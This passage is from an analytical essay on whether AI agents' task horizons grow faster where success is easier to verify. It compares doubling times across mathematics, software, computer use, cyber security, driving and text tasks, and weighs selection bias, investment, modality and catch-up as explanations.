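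The finer ratings depend on how good the verifiers are. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, found that the official verifiers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions, while its own erred mostly by rejecting correct ones. In computer use, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that two earlier automatic judges accepted at least 45% and at least 22% of failed runs. Its own verifier accepted almost none and agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another. The noise in a check therefore depends on the work put into the verifier as well as on the domain.

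*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests a way to measure ease of checking instead of rating it by judgment. It compares how accurately language models check answers with how accurately they produce them. Contest mathematics, school arithmetic, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle were easy to check relative to how hard they were to solve. On tasks such as recalling facts, checking took essentially the same knowledge as solving. This approach can't rate driving or robots. It also can't rely on checking accuracy alone, because models tended to check answers more accurately on the tasks they solved more often.

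### Evidence for the growth claim

Puzzle mathematics has the shortest doubling time in the table and nearly the best ratings. A reader of Kwa's thread pointed out that contest problems are close to ideal for training because they involve only text, need no tools, and have answers that developers already know. The same reader thought, with low confidence, that they would have predicted the fastest growth in contest mathematics and the slowest in Tesla's driving. They had already seen the chart, so this hardly counts as a successful prediction.

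Comparing tasks within software reduces differences in subject and modality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, concludes that AI performance on coding tasks depends mainly on how easily the result can be checked, not on how hard the task is. Systems are strong and improving quickly when they can run a test suite, reproduce a crash or compile the code. On other tasks they fail silently, for example by writing documentation that reads well but contains errors. The review also notes that benchmarks cover exactly the checkable part of the work, so it has good evidence of fast growth on checkable tasks but only thin evidence of slow growth on the rest.

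*ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a web summary of one person's views, makes a bolder version of this comparison. It claims that horizons on easily verified command-line programming tasks are at least 20 times the benchmark figures and are growing faster than exponentially. A 20-fold gap would be more than four doublings, but the summary gives no measurements.

METR's study of maintainers' code reviews gives stronger evidence that horizons are shorter when work is harder to check. On the same issues, the horizon was at least two to three times shorter under human review than under tests. But a stricter standard would have shortened the horizon even if it were no harder to apply.

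Checking whether an agent has broken into a system is at least as easy as checking a bug fix, but Lyptus's cyber security horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 2.9 months for METR's software horizons. Ease of checking can't explain this twofold difference.

### Evidence against it

Computer use is a clear exception to the level claim. Scripts check OSWorld's results in seconds, but its horizon in 2025 was about two minutes. The time needed to write those scripts may help explain this. Each one took Xie and colleagues about two hours, so writing them for a training set of 1,000 tasks would take roughly a year of full-time work. An answer key for mathematics, by contrast, takes almost no time to write down once somebody has solved the problem. The horizon for computer use has grown quickly since 2025, which fits the growth claim.

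Driving is harder to classify because its failures are easy to notice but rare and costly. Anyone can see a collision, and drivers know at once when they have to take over. If that makes driving checkable, its slow growth counts against the growth claim. But at 489 miles per takeover, detecting a 10% improvement between two software versions (with the usual 80% chance of success) would take about 1,400 takeovers per version, or 690,000 miles. The required mileage rises in proportion as the system improves. A test suite, by contrast, runs in minutes however long the program took to write.

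That burden falls more on outsiders than on Tesla. Based on the yearly total the company reports, its customers drive about 26 million miles a day with the system, so the fleet covers 690,000 miles in under an hour. Tesla has plenty of failures to learn from, but their quality is a problem because a takeover may reflect a nervous driver, and the car can't return to the same junction and try again. Karpathy's account of verifiability includes an environment that can be reset, but Wei's five properties don't. Driving therefore fits Karpathy's version of the idea better than Wei's, and anyone who chooses the definition after seeing the growth rate can use driving to support either side.

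The text tasks from ordinary jobs most directly challenge the idea that horizons grow faster where answers are easier to check. People judged every answer, yet Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than for software. The horizons behind that figure are strange, though. At an 80% success rate, the horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the study, but extending the same curve to 50% gives well over 1,000 hours, far longer than any task in the survey.

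Such a flat curve makes doubling times hard to compare, so the table instead estimates what share of a group of tasks agents will complete in a year if they complete half of them today. The estimate combines the doubling time with the slope. The table assumes a slope of 0.6 for software and cyber security, uses the lowest slope that fits the best models on Project Euler, and applies the constant-failure model to driving.

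| Domain | Doubling time | Slope | Success rate a year later on tasks now at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle mathematics | 2.5 months | 0.7 | 97% |
| Software scored by tests | 3.6 months | 0.6 | 88% |
| Computer use | 4 months | 0.57 | 85% |
| Cyber security | 4.7 months | 0.6 | 82% |
| Driving (Tesla) | 14 months | Constant failure rate | 68% |
| Text tasks from ordinary jobs | 2.7 months | 0.08 | 59% |

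On this measure, the text tasks drop from second place to last, and the four domains that programs check all improve faster than the two that people check. Noisy ratings explain only part of the drop. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, as they would if each judged wrongly about 18% of the time. That much noise would flatten the curve by about a third. Correcting for it would raise the text tasks' figure from 59% to about 63%, which is still the lowest.

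How well growth tracks ease of checking thus depends on how growth is measured. A rank correlation equals 1 when two orderings match exactly. For the six domains with data, the rank correlation between ease of checking, as ordered in the first table, and speed of doubling is 0.49. It falls to 0.10 without driving and rises to 0.70 without the text tasks. If growth is measured by the success rate a year later instead, the correlation for all six is 0.77. With six domains, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither measure establishes that growth is faster where checking is easier.

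### The selection problem

METR's nine benchmarks would also be too few to settle the question. With nine domains, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine domains would detect it only about a fifth of the time. A study would need about 30 domains to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The nine doubling times may not be comparable either. Mertens and colleagues point out that METR didn't report the shapes of the success curves for these benchmarks, so nobody can tell how much of the range from 2.5 to 17 months comes from differences in the curves' slopes.

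The more serious problem is that the sample favours domains where success is easy to check, because calculating a horizon requires many attempts and a pass or fail verdict on each. Naam says that judging performance mechanically creates "a sort of selection bias" towards cut-and-dried tasks. METR makes a similar point about software in a caveat about automatic scoring, which Witkin quotes. According to *Veritas*, most tasks collected from real use come without any verifier.

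Many of the domains that would best test the claim have no measured time horizon, so horizon charts would not show it if agents were improving slowly there. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) noted that proving a new drug works can take months or years of laboratory tests. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as another example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

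Leaving out the hardest-to-check domains weakens any correlation between verifiability and growth among those that remain, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. If the true correlation across all work were 0.7, and the measured domains varied half as much in verifiability as work in general, the expected correlation among them would be about 0.44. The lack of a clear pattern among the nine benchmarks is therefore weak evidence against the growth claim.

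Selection can also bias the growth rates. Developers can optimize for a benchmark once it exists, so agents probably improve faster on measured tasks than on similar unmeasured ones. Kwa and colleagues looked for such a gap in three supplementary experiments and found little sign of slower growth on somewhat more realistic software tasks, but they did not rule out much slower growth across the full range of software engineers' work.

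### Other explanations

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that checking was the cause, because easily checked domains have other advantages. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had an AI model rate the tasks of every US occupation on eight properties that matter for reinforcement learning, such as how results are verified, whether a computer can simulate the setting cheaply, and how soon feedback arrives. A single factor accounted for 69% of the variation in the ratings, and all eight properties rose with it. With so much overlap, a comparison of six or nine domains can't isolate the effect of any one property.

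The most obvious alternative explanation is modality. Mathematics, software and most cyber tasks are text, whereas computer use, driving and robotics require vision or movement. Modality explains the length of horizons better than ease of checking does. Checking that a robot has stacked a bowl is as easy as checking that code passes a test, but robots still have horizons of under a minute. Modality explains growth less well, because horizons in computer use have grown about as fast as those in software. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings offer a way to separate the two explanations, since access to programmatic tools was only weakly related to the other properties. Testing agents on the same office task through a command line and through a screen, with the same check at the end, would change the interface while keeping ease of checking constant.

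The amount of available data could also matter, since developers have far more code than recordings of robots. But quantity alone can't be enough, because Tesla has billions of miles of driving data and its measured growth is slow. Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe an economic model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia in which verifiability and frequent rewards determine how much useful training data a task generates. In that model, poor verifiability partly explains a shortage of useful data.

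Investment has better theoretical support. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends, steady exponential growth in METR's horizons and steady exponential growth in the computing power that developers use for research and training. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also require computing power, and derive a simple relationship:

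$$\frac{d\log h}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log R}{dt}$$

Here *h* is the horizon, *R* is the computing power used for research and training, and *c* is a constant. Halving the growth rate of *R* would halve the growth rate of *h*. If *c* were the same in every domain, the 17-month and 2.5-month doubling times in METR's comparison would imply that *R* was growing nearly seven times as fast in the faster domain as in the slower one.

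Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained by the same methods. After they allowed for the different starting levels of each family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizons, and 95% once they corrected for inefficient training. Extra computing power therefore lengthened horizons by similar proportions on different benchmarks. This is mild evidence against the idea that some domains respond much better to computing power than others, but it mainly concerns model size and training data, not reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive because it comes from only two model families.

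Other estimates also give investment a large role. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 46% of horizon growth to software improvements, with a range of 31 to 71%, which leaves about half for other inputs such as computing power. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

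Investment is a rival explanation to ease of checking only if developers choose domains for other reasons, such as how much customers will pay for coding agents. If they invest where training works best, ease of checking affects growth through spending. IEEE Spectrum reports that AI companies are investing billions in environments for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training method at least partly guides where they invest. A direct test would compare growth per dollar in each domain, but companies don't publish their spending by domain.

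Some occupations could help show whether verifiability or investment drives growth in task horizons. Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate power plant operators and railroad conductors as well suited to reinforcement learning because their work has verifiable outcomes and immediate feedback, although both occupations score low on an older index of exposure to language models. If verifiability drives growth, agents should improve quickly at this work after a modest investment, but if the size of the investment matters most, agents should lag until developers spend as much on it as on coding.

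The reliability a task requires affects the progress people notice more than it affects how fast horizons grow. Driverless cars need to be much more reliable than coding agents, which are useful even if they succeed only half the time. In an Epoch AI essay, Ho estimates that requiring 99% success would shorten a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. But Kwa used the same 50% threshold for driving as for the other domains. High standards can therefore explain why driverless cars took so long to arrive, but not why Tesla's horizon grew more slowly than the others on the same chart.

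The last alternative is catch-up. Another reader of Kwa's thread noticed that domains that started with short horizons had mostly grown faster than those that started with long ones. Measurement noise could produce some of this pattern. Suppose two domains have identical horizons that double every four months, but researchers' first measurement is half the true value in one domain and twice the true value in the other. If they measure both accurately a year later, the domain that seemed to start lower will appear to have doubled every three months, and the other every six.

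The computer-use data didn't exist when the reader made the observation, so they can be used to test it. Computer use started with by far the shortest horizon, so strong catch-up should have made its horizon grow faster than software's. Instead, it doubled about every 4.2 months between spring 2025 and June 2026, no faster than software's. Catch-up may have sped up progress in contest mathematics, but it is not a general rule.

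### A before-and-after test

Timing could separate checking from properties of a domain that never change, such as whether it involves images. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became widespread around the end of 2024. If it drives growth, easily checked domains should have sped up at about that time and other domains should not have. The useful quantity is a difference between differences:

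$$\text{effect} = \left(g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{checkable}} - \left(g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{other}}$$

Here *g* is the number of doublings per year. Subtracting the change in the other domains removes the effect of anything that sped up every domain, such as a general rise in computing power.

| Domain | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
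| Software | 1.6 doublings a year | 3.3 to 4.1 | The break is at the start of 2024 |
| Cyber security (Lyptus) | 1.2 (whole period since 2019) | 2.1 (since 2024) | The periods overlap |
| Computer use | 2.9 (April 2024 to spring 2025) | 2.9 (to June 2026) | The change in training falls inside the first period |
| Puzzle mathematics | No data | 4.9 | The series starts in 2025 |
| Text tasks from ordinary jobs | Steady from mid-2024 | Steady to late 2025 | Only about two quarters before the change |
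| Driving (Tesla) | 0.9 | No stable trend | The tracker rose 20-fold and fell back |

Horizon growth sped up in software and cyber security, as the training explanation predicts, but the acceleration in software is less certain than it looks. On METR's new suite, the 95% intervals for the doubling time are 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 107 to 161 days since 2023, which do not quite overlap. On the old suite, METR (2026) gives an interval of 129 to 211 days since 2023, which overlaps heavily with the longer trend. The early figures may also be unreliable. One frontier-lab researcher in *AI Researchers' Views* considered the pre-2024 horizons "flaky" because very short tasks are hard to time accurately.

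The dates don't match well either, because METR's faster trend starts with models released in early 2024, several months before verifiable rewards became common. But a trend fitted only to models released since January 2024 can't show whether growth changed in January or in December. Refitting METR's public data with a break at each possible month would show which date fits best, though the range of plausible dates would be wide because few models have set records.

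The text tasks are the closest thing to a comparison group. Mertens and colleagues fitted one steady trend to models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and separate estimates for each quarter followed it reasonably well. They found no significant change in the slope. This fits the prediction that progress on work judged by people would not speed up when the training changed. But a comparison group needs a long record from before the change, and this one has only about two quarters, so a moderate acceleration could easily go undetected.

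Training on one domain may also improve performance in others, which would undermine the test. Yin and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat requests raised mathematics scores, and training on mathematics raised scores on short programs. If practice on checkable problems teaches models to plan or to correct their errors, agents will improve at judgement tasks too. The difference between the two groups will then understate the effect of ease of checking, and finding no difference would show only that the benefits had spread.

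In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a comment that reinforcement learning had until recently worked only for mathematics, logic and code, and had just started to work for questions that a model answers by searching for facts. If that is right, progress in factual search should have sped up several months after progress in mathematics. If several domains each sped up after reinforcement learning started to work in them, and the starting dates differed, it would be less likely that some unrelated event caused all the changes. No published series of task horizons for factual search seems to exist.

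### Studies that come close

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared measured verifiability with the growth of horizons across domains. Among the closest studies, Tomei and Klein Teeselink measure suitability for training but not progress, and they name validating that measure against actual automation as a next step. Mertens and colleagues did not measure verifiability, but they found that newer models had improved by similar amounts in most job families. This seems to count against the claim that horizons grow faster where checking is easier, though all their tasks were text and people judged all of them.

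The two studies could be combined, because both use tasks from the same US government database. Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published a score from 0 to 100 for each task, which is the rescaled average of its eight ratings. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, office and administrative jobs 53.2, and construction 7.6. These averages can't be compared directly with Mertens and colleagues' results for job families, because physical tasks automatically score zero and construction has many of them. The comparison would have to use only tasks that both studies scored and that need no physical work.

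Mertens and colleagues evaluated 6,648 tasks. If most of them had a training score, researchers could test whether success rates rose faster between older and newer models on tasks with higher verification scores, after allowing for length and job family. A sample that large could detect a correlation of about 0.04, compared with the 0.7 needed across nine domains. Noise in the human ratings would weaken the test, since each task has only a few rated answers. AI models also produced all the training scores, although three models' rankings of the tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. Even so, the test would cover tasks that vary widely in how easy they are to check, and it would avoid the assumption that human working time measures difficulty equally well in every domain.
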